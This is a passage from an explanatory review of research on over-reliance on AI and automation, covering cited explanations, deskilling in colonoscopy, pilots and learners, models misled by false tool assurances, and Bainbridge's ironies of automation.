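This is less surprising if we think of an explanation as an argument for the answer. A model can produce a plausible argument for a wrong diagnosis as easily as for a right one, and a reader who cannot test the reasons learns only that the model has given some. According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026), explanations do reduce over-reliance when they make checking the output easier than doing the task alone. If an AI reports that an invoice is wrong and points to the line where the tax was added twice, an accountant can confirm this in seconds. But if it explains that the invoice fits a pattern typical of errors, she still has to check every line.

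Citations should be a useful kind of explanation because the reader can open the source. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 46 dermatology physicians using CORA, a system that looks up medical literature and cites it. The physicians answered exam-style questions alone, saw CORA's answer and sources, rated whether each source supported the answer, and then gave a final answer. The researchers used CORA's real errors instead of planting them. Over 736 decisions, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

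The physicians' ratings of the sources went with large differences in what they did next.

| Physician's view of the citations | Switched to CORA's answer when it was right and they were wrong | Gave up a right answer when CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

Chanda and colleagues warn that citations that appear to support wrong advice make physicians less able to resist it. But the numbers in the right-hand column are small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. The physicians judged the support themselves, so some may have found the answer convincing first and then read the source generously, in which case the citation did not cause the change of mind.

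It was reasonable to follow an answer that seemed well supported. In the cases in the top row, CORA was right and the physician wrong 121 times, while the physician was right and CORA wrong 23 times. When no citation seemed to support CORA's answer, these counts were 50 and 25, so CORA was still right more often, yet the physicians seldom switched to its answer. Together, the paper's counts imply that CORA was right in about 87.5% of the decisions. The physicians would have scored higher by accepting every answer CORA gave, though they would then have caught none of its errors.

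### Staged errors and everyday use

Most of these experiments used far more wrong advice than people meet in ordinary work, and in many of them the researchers wrote it.

| Experiment | Source of the wrong advice | Share of advice that was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Beck and colleagues | Researchers wrote it | 4 or 7 of 10 |
| The 2025 trial of 44 physicians | Researchers planted it | 3 of 6, in one group |
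| Dratsch and colleagues | Researchers simulated an AI | 12 of 50 |
| Kahn and colleagues | Researchers assigned it at random | About half |
| Jones and colleagues | A model argued for assigned answers | None, half or all of the first four |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | A model's own errors, on questions chosen to produce them | Nearly all |
| Rosbach and colleagues | A working AI's own errors | Substantial errors on about half the images |
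| Chanda and colleagues | A working AI's own errors | About 1 in 8 |

Researchers plant errors in these trials because an accurate AI would make too few to study. If an AI is wrong in 2% of cases, 44 doctors with six cases each would see only about five errors in total. Planting errors also lets researchers assign good and bad advice at random, so the trials can show that wrong advice causes worse decisions.

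These experiments don't show how often people catch errors in everyday use. The rate might well be lower there. A participant who sees the AI fail in three of six cases has reason to grow suspicious, while a user who sees it fail once in fifty may have stopped looking, as people did when a single failure came late in Molloy and Parasuraman's experiment. The rate could also be higher, because a doctor knows her own patients, can order another test, and has more to lose than a volunteer reading a written case. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomized evidence on language models in diagnosis comes from written cases or structured tasks rather than live consultations.

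A lower catch rate would not necessarily mean more harm. If people catch 60% of errors in an experiment where half the advice is wrong, they let through 20 errors per 100 cases. If the everyday AI is wrong in 2% of cases and they catch only 20% of its errors, they let through 1.6 per 100.

### AI models that rely on tools

AI models now use tools, and they can also accept a wrong output without checking it. Liu and Gao studied language models that look for security flaws in code using notes from an analysis program. They gave the models true notes, false assurances that the code had a safeguard it lacked, and false alarms that a safeguard was missing when it was there. The models also had the code, so they could have checked either kind of false claim against it.

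In 16,572 trials with models from four companies, false assurances lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same parts of the code. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy and often raised it, because the models looked for the safeguard and found it. The models also disputed false alarms far more often than false assurances. True notes barely improved accuracy. The effect of false assurances varied in size between models, but Liu and Gao found it again when they repeated the test on seven new ones.

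The pattern resembles omission errors in people but may have different causes. A language model auditing one piece of code has no second task competing for its attention and does not get tired or bored, so the usual explanations for complacency do not obviously apply.

Telling the models to treat the notes with caution did not reliably help them. When one model that had been given false assurances checked each claim against the code in a separate step, and was then shown which claims had failed, it recovered 12 points of accuracy. A second model gained about half as much, which could have been chance. Without such a step, a person supervising the model may see only its verdict that the code is safe, and would have to read the tool's notes to find the false assurance behind it.

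## Deskilling: losing a skill, or never gaining it

Suppose the program that marks breast scans breaks down for a week, and a radiologist who relies on it finds fewer cancers than the hospital's radiologists found before they had it. She may have lost some of her ability to find faint tumours by herself, which would be deskilling. But if she trained with the program running, she may never have learned to do this. Or she may still be able to do it but search less hard because reading without help now seems slow. She might also read scans alone as well as ever but have become worse at noticing when the program's marks are wrong, a loss that would appear only once the program was working again.

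| What has happened | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
| A skill has decayed | After months or years with the machine, people do worse unaided than they once did, and worse than similar people who kept practising |
| People never acquired the skill | Novices who learn with the machine do worse on a later unaided test than novices who learn without it |
| People try less hard | They give up sooner or search for less time, and recover when they have a reason to try |
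| People have become worse at checking | They catch fewer errors in the machine's output than they used to, even if they can still do the task themselves |

The manager needs to know which it is, because a refresher course would not help a radiologist who can find the tumours but has stopped trying, and would not be enough for one who never learned. A radiologist's results from a single week aren't enough to tell. The manager would also have to know what she could do before, how long she had gone without practice and how hard she was trying.

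### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence that AI deskills experts comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor draws a camera back through the patient's bowel and looks for polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

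In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI that points out possible polyps on the screen, but doctors there still did some colonoscopies without it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared these unaided colonoscopies with those from the three months before the AI was introduced. The 19 doctors had an average of 28 years' experience, according to Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%) before the AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 unaided ones (22.4%) afterwards. After adjusting for differences such as the patients' age and sex, the researchers estimated that the odds of finding an adenoma fell by about 31% (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

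Budzyń and his co-author Marcin Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the fall occurred at several centres and among most of the doctors, which they took as a sign of "a genuine change in behavior". But each doctor did only about 76 of these colonoscopies on average, which Zhou notes was too few to analyse the doctors individually.

A before-and-after comparison also reflects anything else that changed that winter. The later group had more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, so detection should have risen, but unrecorded differences between the patients could still have lowered it. After the AI was introduced, the date of the examination was supposed to determine whether a patient's doctor used it, but Zhou finds it unclear whether everyone in the unaided group was assigned this way. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, suggested that the doctors may simply have been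 busier. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the later three months, including those with AI, up from 795.

The ASCO Post reports that the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies when using AI, which was also below the 28.4% they found before they had AI. Tired doctors or healthier patients would explain this, since either would lower detection both with and without AI. Deskilling could also explain it, if the AI made up for only part of the skill the doctors had lost.

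Even if the AI caused the whole fall, lack of practice is an unlikely reason, because these doctors had done colonoscopies for decades and were still doing nearly half of them unaided. More plausibly, they had begun to search differently. Zhou mentions an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when an AI was marking polyps. A doctor who gets used to waiting for the marks might keep the habit when there are none. The study did not report how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel, which would help show whether they were trying less hard.

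### Later colonoscopy studies

*Augmentation or erosion?* looked for direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians and found only the Polish study. Two other studies have since tested for deskilling and found none. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

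| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with the AI. Once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after losing the AI than before getting it.

This test is weaker than the number of colonoscopies suggests. The AI made no clear difference to the experienced doctors while they had it, so they may have paid it too little attention for it to change their habits. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and two years of ordinary improvement could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

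The Polish and Norwegian results are closer than they look. For experienced doctors, the Norwegian odds ratio was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. A true ratio of 0.8 would fit both studies and mean a fall from 28.4% to about 24%. The Norwegian measure also excludes the smallest polyps. The Polish doctors may have been missing those, since they found as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before.

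Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Any harm might therefore be temporary, rather than a lasting loss of skill like that of a pianist who hasn't played for ten years.

In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) studied a Japanese hospital that had AI in half its colonoscopy rooms. Over three years, the doctors' unaided detection did not decline, and those with high detection rates at the start got better. Timing doesn't explain this result, however, because the doctors worked with and without AI in the same period. Again, three more years of experience may have hidden some loss of skill.

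Henry and East, in a 2026 letter headed *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, point to a different problem in the Japanese data. In groups of equal size, doctors found 31 invasive cancers without AI and only 16 with it. They suggest that the AI may distract doctors with trivial polyps. Okumura, in *Reply to Henry and East*, answers that the cancers averaged 2 cm across and that the two groups of patients probably differed in unmeasured ways. If Henry and East are right, the AI harms doctors' attention while it is on, which is serious but is not deskilling.

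### Pilots flying by hand

Airline pilots are a better test of skill decay, because many have let automation do most of the flying for years. Lisanne Bainbridge warned in the 1980s that unused skills deteriorate. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and varied how much automation they could use.

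The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft fairly well by hand, even those who said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. Without the map display, they struggled to keep track of the aircraft's position and decide on the next navigation step, and they were slow to recognise that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

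Casner and colleagues had no scores from earlier in the pilots' careers, so they could not measure decline directly. But airline pilots have to learn these skills to qualify, so decay is more likely here than a failure to learn. The pilots retained their manual skills better than their mental ones, which does not fit the picture of deskilling as clumsiness at the controls. Recognising a failed instrument is a checking skill, which pilots need even if they never intend to fly by hand.

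The link with mind-wandering suggests that pilots can maintain some of their mental skill by following what the automation is doing and asking themselves what it should do next. But the study had 16 pilots and no random assignment, so the link may equally arise because pilots who find navigation hard are more inclined to let their minds drift.

### Learning with an AI at hand

Most experiments on AI and skill study people who are learning something new, so they can show a failure to acquire a skill but not the decay of an old one. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, stresses that what people produce with an AI is poor evidence of what they can do without it. In a trial with about a thousand high-school students, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, let some students practise mathematics with GPT-4.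 Fan reports that these students did 48% better in practice than students who worked without AI, but 17% worse in an exam where they couldn't use it. Another group, whose version gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions, did 127% better in practice and showed no detectable loss in the exam.

The students who did worse in the exam had learned little from their practice problems, because the machine was solving them, but they had not forgotten any mathematics.

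Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found something similar among 52 people, most of them professional or freelance developers. Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half had a chatbot that could write all the code if asked. On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, the chatbot group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The chatbot did not make people significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it.

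The gap was widest on questions about debugging, or finding what is wrong with a piece of code. Shen and Tamkin chose the quiz topics with oversight in mind. They tested debugging, reading code and understanding concepts, but not writing code, because a search or an AI can easily fix syntax errors. This result is therefore the closest these experiments come to measuring skill at checking. Developers without the chatbot ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves, which is probably how they learned to debug.

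Developers who used the chatbot in different ways learned very different amounts. Four who had it write everything averaged 39%. Seven who asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors averaged 65%, almost the same as people with no AI. Two who had it write the code and then asked it questions until they understood the answer averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and the developers chose their own approach, so the more curious ones may have learned more whichever they used.

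In a 12-week chess trial, more than 200 students got automatic tips from an AI at important moments in their training games, and half could also ask for help whenever they liked. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, written by one of the researchers, reports that the students who could ask for help improved by 30% and the others by 64%. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the gap remained in tests some weeks later.

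Everyone in the chess trial improved, so nobody lost a skill. Both groups had some AI, so the trial doesn't show whether AI slowed learning compared with having none. The students with the help button learned more slowly than the other group, partly because they played 24% fewer games. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, that would have cut it from 64% to about 49%, and the rest of the gap would come from learning less per game. By the last week these students were asking for help about 11 times a game, up from five in the first week, although they knew it was bad for their chess.

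Longer observational studies have found similar results but are harder to interpret. The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost* describes 30 months of records from Chinese secondary schools, in which pupils who said they used AI got better homework grades but scored up to 24% lower in exams. Some of that gap could arise because pupils who are already falling behind have more reason to use AI. *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on logic puzzles in which people were matched with comparable peers to try to reduce this problem. Heavy users of the AI still did worse than their matches, while light users did about as well as people who used none.

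### Giving up after ten minutes with AI

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In each, some people answered a series of questions with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The AI then disappeared without warning, and everyone got three more questions to answer alone. They could skip any question, and their pay did not depend on how well they did.

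| Experiment | People analysed | Correct, after AI | Correct, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The second row gives the most reliable result for fractions. In the first experiment, the researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the early problems. This removed people who were bad at fractions from the group without AI, but missed those in the AI group who had copied its answers. The researchers corrected this in the second experiment by testing people before the AI appeared. The gap in correct answers shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

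American adults learned fractions at school, and a quarter of an hour with a chatbot can't have erased that knowledge. Liu and colleagues emphasise persistence instead. They treat skipping a problem as a sign of motivation, independent of ability, because wrong guesses weren't penalised. But the people without AI had also just worked through 11 or 12 problems by themselves, and had seen the right answer whenever they made a mistake. Someone out of practice finds problems harder and may skip them for that reason, so the experiments can't separate the effect of lower effort from that of missed practice.

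A bonus for correct answers on the final three questions would have helped to separate the two. If people who had used the AI caught up when offered the bonus, they had not been trying as hard as they could. The researchers did not test anyone later, and they say they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days. It may be only irritation at having to do by hand what a machine was doing a minute earlier.

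In the second experiment, people who said they had used the AI mainly to get answers later solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints. People who had ignored the AI solved 89%, compared with 77% for those who had never had access to it. Ignoring the AI is unlikely to have made people better at fractions, so those who ignored it were probably keener or more able to begin with. Similar differences may explain part of the gap between people who asked for answers and those who asked for hints.

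### When people learn more with AI

Other experiments have found that AI helps people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. About half were allowed to use AI. In a test immediately afterwards, without AI, these students scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the rest, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, and they wrote better essays without AI. Only about 70% of the students allowed to use AI did so. Assuming access made no difference to those who didn't use it, the immediate gain for those who did was about 10 points.

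The instructions may largely explain why these students learned more with AI while Shen and Tamkin's developers learned less. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn, and paid them partly according to how well they did. The developers were told to finish as fast as they could for a flat $150, which gave them a strong reason to let a chatbot write the code. Most of the students who used AI asked it to explain things, and only 9% mainly had it do the work. That 9% handed in better essays on the day, but their advantage was gone a week later.

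The tests also differed. The students had to recall and explain what they had read, and a good explanation may be enough for that. The developers had to work out why a program fails, which seems to take practice. The evidence is mixed even for factual knowledge. Fan cites an experiment by André Barcaui with 120 people, in which those who had studied with unrestricted chatbot use scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later.

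People may learn most when they do the work and the AI comments on it. Fan also describes a trial by Kumar and colleagues in which 968 people practised writing with empathy while an AI judged their attempts and advised them. They improved by nearly one standard deviation, a very large effect. Fan thinks that whether AI helps or harms learning probably depends on who does the thinking, but points out that no experiment has assigned this at random. Researchers can choose who gets a tool that offers hints, but they can't make people think about the hints.

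There is less evidence from workplaces. Contractor and Reyes mention a study of patent lawyers by David Autor and colleagues, in which drafting with an AI improved the later unaided work of senior lawyers but not of junior ones. Senior lawyers can presumably see why the AI's wording is better than their own, and remember it. In medicine, a 2025 study by Orzeszko and colleagues found that trainees who had AI in their first colonoscopy training later scored better on measures of quality, but the study used past records and did not assign trainees at random. In 2023, Guillaume Chassagnon and colleagues concluded that AI assistance was not an effective way to teach radiology residents to read chest X-rays.

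### If the tool is always there

People often argue that losing a skill doesn't matter if the tool is always available. Few people can still do long division quickly, and hardly anyone minds, because calculators are everywhere and almost never wrong.

The reply mostly works for the calculator. A shopkeeper can forget long division without harm, but she still has to notice that three items at £4 can't come to £120, because she may have pressed a wrong key. That takes a rough sense of the answer, which is a different skill from working it out exactly. Liu and colleagues add that children who never master fractions will struggle with algebra. This is a good reason to teach fractions, but it doesn't apply to adults who learned algebra long ago and have since forgotten how to divide by hand.

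A satnav fails more often, and a driver who has never learned to navigate may be stuck when it does. Usually she will only be late, because she can pull over, ask someone or wait for the signal to return. To catch the satnav's mistakes, she needs to do little more than read road signs and know roughly which way she should be heading.

Unlike a driver, a pilot can't stop to relearn a skill she has lost. If the automation disconnects, she has to fly the aircraft at once, and if an instrument fails, she has to notice before she acts on a false reading. A loss of skill that would delay a driver by ten minutes can therefore kill everyone on a plane, even if cockpit automation fails far less often than a satnav.

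Colonoscopy allows a rough calculation of how often a tool must be there. Zhou cites a review of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without it, a gain of 8 points. Suppose that doctors who use AI also lose 6 points whenever it is off, as the Polish figures suggest at face value. If they use it in a share $a$ of colonoscopies, overall detection changes by

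$$8a - 6(1-a),$$

which is positive when $a$ is above 6/14, or about 43%. A clinic that has the AI on nearly all the time would then come out well ahead, as the objection predicts.

Budzyń and his co-authors raise the possibility that some doctors in those trials had already become worse at unaided colonoscopy through using AI. Part of the 8-point gain would then only restore detection that had been lost through AI use. If this made the unaided rate in the trials 6 points too low, the true gain would be only 2 points, and the AI would have to be on more than 75% of the time to improve detection overall. In Poland, doctors with the AI on found fewer adenomas than they had found unaided before it was introduced, so if deskilling caused all of that fall, even constant use would not have made up for it. Detection with AI also depends on the doctor's skill, since she still has to find what the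 AI misses and steer the camera so that adenomas come into view.

Whether losing a skill matters depends on what the skill is for. Some skills, such as long division or remembering the exact syntax of a programming language, are useful only for producing the output, and people can let these go if the machine is reliable. Others, such as estimating a total or debugging, are needed to judge the machine's output. A few, such as flying by hand, are needed to take over when the machine stops. A person may need to judge work she couldn't do herself. For example, an accountant can find a mistake in a set of accounts by checking that the totals agree, even if she couldn't prepare the accounts in the time available.

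People often learn to judge work by producing it themselves. Shen and Tamkin reasonably treated writing code as the less important skill for a supervisor, but the developers who wrote their own code were the ones who learned to debug it. A developer with twenty years' experience can probably leave the writing to an AI and still recognise bad code, at least for a while, but a beginner who does the same may never learn to recognise it.

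## The paradox of automation: better machines and harder human tasks

The paradox of automation is that as machines become more capable and reliable, people have to step in less often, but when they do, the task is harder and they are less prepared for it. They get little practice at dealing with failures, and the failures that remain are often ones the machine's designers did not know how to handle either. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) made this argument, mostly about industrial plants, with some examples from cockpits.

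### Bainbridge's argument

The argument has four premises:

1. Designers automate what they can and leave people the tasks they cannot automate.
2. One of these tasks is watching for rare failures, which people cannot do well for long.
3. Another is taking over after a failure, which needs skill and a current picture of what the process is doing.
4. The skill fades without use, and people who are not controlling the process do not build up the picture.

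Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training operators. An operator who deals with alarms all day gets plenty of practice on the job, but one who almost never has to step in must get that practice through training.

The tasks that automation leaves to people may not make a sensible job. For example, a computer might run a chemical plant in normal conditions and shut it down, while people start it up and deal with anything abnormal. Bainbridge complains that designers often give little thought to supporting people in such a mixture of tasks.

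Bainbridge cites Norman Mackworth's vigilance studies, published in 1950, as evidence that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. Requiring the operator to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

To show what taking over involves, she compares experienced operators, who bring a process to a new level smoothly with few actions, with inexperienced ones, who overshoot and have to correct. Someone who has only monitored for years may overshoot too, and then find it hard to tell whether the plant is misbehaving or they have misjudged their own action. Operators who controlled plants by hand used to arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who responds to an alarm has no such time,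 and needs more skill than usual because something has probably gone wrong.

### Ways around the problem

Bainbridge overstated the problem by calling sustained watching "impossible". In Molloy and Parasuraman's 1996 experiment, people who had nothing to do but monitor got worse over time only if the task was simple, so how well people keep watching depends partly on how dull the task is. But the sessions lasted only 30 minutes, and a control-room shift lasts many hours, so it would still be unwise to depend on someone watching a quiet display.

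Bainbridge proposes using alarms to detect failures. Suppose a control system fails once in 1,000 days and its alarm misses one failure in 100. If the two fail independently, a failure without a warning will occur about once in 100,000 days, or 270 years. But if both depend on the same sensor, a single fault can disable them together, and failures without a warning could be far more common. Bainbridge asks who will notice when the alarm system stops working, and suggests "alarms on alarms" where necessary. Even if a perfect alarm replaced human monitoring, someone would still have to work out what is wrong and what to do about it.

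When a process is simple and cheap to stop, the machine can shut itself down and give people time to diagnose the fault. Bainbridge accepts this as the straightforward solution, but it does not work for an aircraft in flight. She wants a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, for failures that develop within seconds, as some do in a nuclear reactor. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says, the plant should not be built. Her argument therefore applies mainly to processes that are dangerous or expensive to stop, and to failures that develop slowly enough for a person to help.

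Some automation leaves the user almost nothing to do. Lifts once had attendants who drove them, but now a passenger presses a button, and if the lift gets stuck she presses another and waits for a mechanic. A mechanic who looks after 200 lifts, each failing once a year, repairs about four a week and so stays in practice. This arrangement works because a stuck passenger can wait for an expert, which a pilot with a failed instrument cannot do.

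Automation can make the remaining human task harder, as Bainbridge argues, and still improve safety by preventing far more accidents than it makes harder to recover from. Her argument is therefore compatible with the record of aviation, where airliners have become much more automated since the 1970s and flying has become much safer. That record also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from automation, since engines, weather forecasting and air traffic control improved too. Part of it may come from following Bainbridge's own advice, because airlines regularly send pilots to simulators to practise emergencies, which she recommends for systems that seldom fail. She warns, though, that no simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has thought of, so operators need to practise general problem-solving strategies as well as set responses.

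In *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) looked for the same problems in three fields that depend on complex technology. They concluded that machines had become faster and more reliable but "the ironies are still there". They relied on published and reported cases, and they acknowledge that this makes it hard to say how widespread the problems are. Such cases show that the paradox can still cause trouble, but not whether it causes more or less than in 1983.

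### Checking a machine that decides better

Bainbridge also argues that if designers can fully specify how to make a decision, a computer can make it faster than a person, take more factors into account and apply the criteria more exactly. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly, and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. If the company installed the computer because human judgment was not good enough for the task, the operator's judgment of the results may be wrong too.

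Suppose a program sets a patient's drug dose from forty measurements. A doctor will notice a dose ten times too large, but probably not one that is 20% too large, because a dose that size would be right for some other patient. Practising dose calculations might not help her catch the smaller error if the program was introduced because doctors' calculations were less accurate. Unlike the loss of skill, the difficulty of spotting such errors exists from the first day the program is used.

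But people can sometimes check work they could not have done as well themselves. If a program produces the monthly rota for 200 nurses, a manager can confirm that every shift is covered and that nobody is on two wards at once. She may also have information that the program lacks, such as that one of the nurses has broken a leg. But she can't tell whether a fairer or cheaper rota was possible. Bainbridge's objection is strongest when a person can check a decision only by making it again, and doing so better than the machine did.

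Bainbridge's remedy is for the computer to use methods, and work at a pace, that the operator can follow, even if this is less efficient and the company loses some of the advantage it bought the computer for. She also cites a study reported by Arye Ephrath in 1980 in which a computer aid made overall performance worse, because the operator made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to the workload.

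### When a better machine lets more errors through

If people catch fewer errors as a machine improves, the improvement can backfire. Let $q$ be the machine's error rate and $c$ the catch rate. The share of cases that end in an uncaught error is then

$$q(1-c).$$

Suppose a machine makes an error in 1% of cases and people catch 80% of those errors. Then 0.2% of cases end in an uncaught error. The table compares this machine with two better ones, assuming the catch rate falls to 30% for both.

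| Machine's error rate | Catch rate | Errors per 10,000 cases | Caught | Uncaught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| 0.5% | 30% | 50 | 15 | 35 |
| 0.1% | 30% | 10 | 3 | 7 |

If the machine makes half as many errors but people become worse at catching them, uncaught errors can rise, here from 0.2% to 0.35% of cases. If it makes a tenth as many and people become just as bad at catching them as in the first case, uncaught errors still fall to 0.07%.

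In general, if the error rate falls from $q_1$ to $q_2$ while the catch rate goes from $c_1$ to $c_2$, uncaught errors increase when

$$\frac{1-c_2}{1-c_1} > \frac{q_1}{q_2}.$$

Improving a machine increases the number of errors that go uncaught if the share people miss grows by a larger factor than the machine's errors shrink. For example, if people miss 20% of the original machine's errors and the improved machine makes half as many, more errors will go uncaught only if people miss over 40% of them.

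Small improvements are easier to cancel. If the machine makes 10% fewer errors, a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 77% is enough. A large improvement may be impossible to cancel, because once the machine errs in fewer than 0.2% of cases, fewer errors get through than before even if nobody checks. This happens when the machine improves by a factor of more than $1/(1-c_1)$, where $c_1$ is the original catch rate. That factor is 5 for a catch rate of 80% and 50 for a catch rate of 98%.

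The catch rate can also fall without anyone becoming less careful. Suppose 50 of the original 100 errors were obvious and people caught all of them, while the other 50 were subtle and people caught 30. If engineers eliminate the obvious errors, the catch rate drops from 80% to 60%, but the same 20 errors get through. The number of missed errors can rise only if people start missing errors they would once have caught, or if the new machine makes errors of a new kind. A manager who sees the catch rate fall after an upgrade should therefore find out which errors remain before blaming the staff.

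There is little direct evidence that catch rates fall as steeply as in the table. In a 1993 experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues found a drop of about that size when the automation's reliability was constant rather than varying, but they did not test what happens when a machine gets better.

Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, tested reliability more directly. Each of their 96 participants monitored several automated displays that were 70%, 85% or 95% reliable. Participants caught much the same share of failures at all three levels. If that share stays constant, uncaught errors fall in proportion to the machine's errors, so people would miss a sixth as many at 95% reliability as at 70%.

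This is evidence against the paradox, but it may not apply to a machine that improves as a whole. Eye-tracking showed that people divided their attention about equally among the displays, and Foroughi and colleagues infer that people trust a group of automated displays as a single system. If so, making every display 95% reliable might still have led people to watch less. Even the most reliable display failed far more often than most automation in a cockpit or power station. People caught fewer failures when they were busier, and failed to notice the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. A catch rate measured mainly on false alarms would therefore overstate how often people catch misses.

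### When the machine does more of the task

Automation can also advance by taking over more of a task. Researchers call the extent of this takeover the degree of automation. They commonly divide a task into the stages of gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a hospital, one system might alert a nurse to abnormal symptoms, another might diagnose the illness, a third might recommend a drug, and a pump might deliver it. The degree of automation is higher if the machine handles later stages or leaves people less control within a stage.

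In 2007, Ericka Rovira and colleagues measured how wrong advice from an automated aid affected decisions in a simulated military command task. People made the right decision 89% of the time without the aid and 70% of the time when its advice was wrong. Correct advice could have raised accuracy by at most 11 percentage points, while wrong advice lowered it by 19. On these figures, the aid would have to be right at least 63% of the time to improve accuracy overall.

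In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. When the machine worked properly, people with more automation performed better and tended to report less workload. But they performed worse when it failed, and they were less aware of what was going on. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues compare this to felling trees, where the tallest fall hardest.

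In their meta-analysis, Onnasch and colleagues used rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1, to measure the link between the degree of automation and performance. The average correlation was 0.51 in routine work and −0.34 when the automation broke down and people had to do the task by hand, though only nine of the experiments had measured performance after a breakdown. The researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment by whether they differed significantly, so the correlations show the direction of the effect but not its size. A small experiment that failed to detect a real drop in performance would count as showing no drop.

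The harm seemed greatest when the machine went from analysing information to choosing the action. Across the six experiments that compared these two kinds of automation, the correlation after a breakdown was −0.90. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people who choose actions themselves stay better informed about the situation. This is plausible, but only two of the six experiments appear to have tested a breakdown, and both came from Manzey's research group.

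A higher degree of automation can still be worthwhile when it makes failures harder to handle. Suppose it saves one minute in each routine case and adds 60 minutes to each failure. It saves time overall as long as fewer than one case in 61 is a failure. If a failure can kill someone, time is the wrong measure, and a designer may reasonably keep people involved in choosing actions even though this slows routine work.

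### Evidence from realistic control rooms

Most participants in the experiments that Onnasch and colleagues combined were students doing simplified tasks. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubt that the results apply to professionals in complex workplaces. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), they reanalysed four studies run in realistic simulators of nuclear control rooms.

In one of these, from 1998, plant experts had classified six scenarios by how automated they were. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce the classification from records of what the automatic devices and the operators had done, but they could get almost any answer by changing the formula. The degree of automation is easy to define when an experimenter builds two versions of one aid, but it may not be a single measurable quantity in a plant where many devices start and stop as conditions change.

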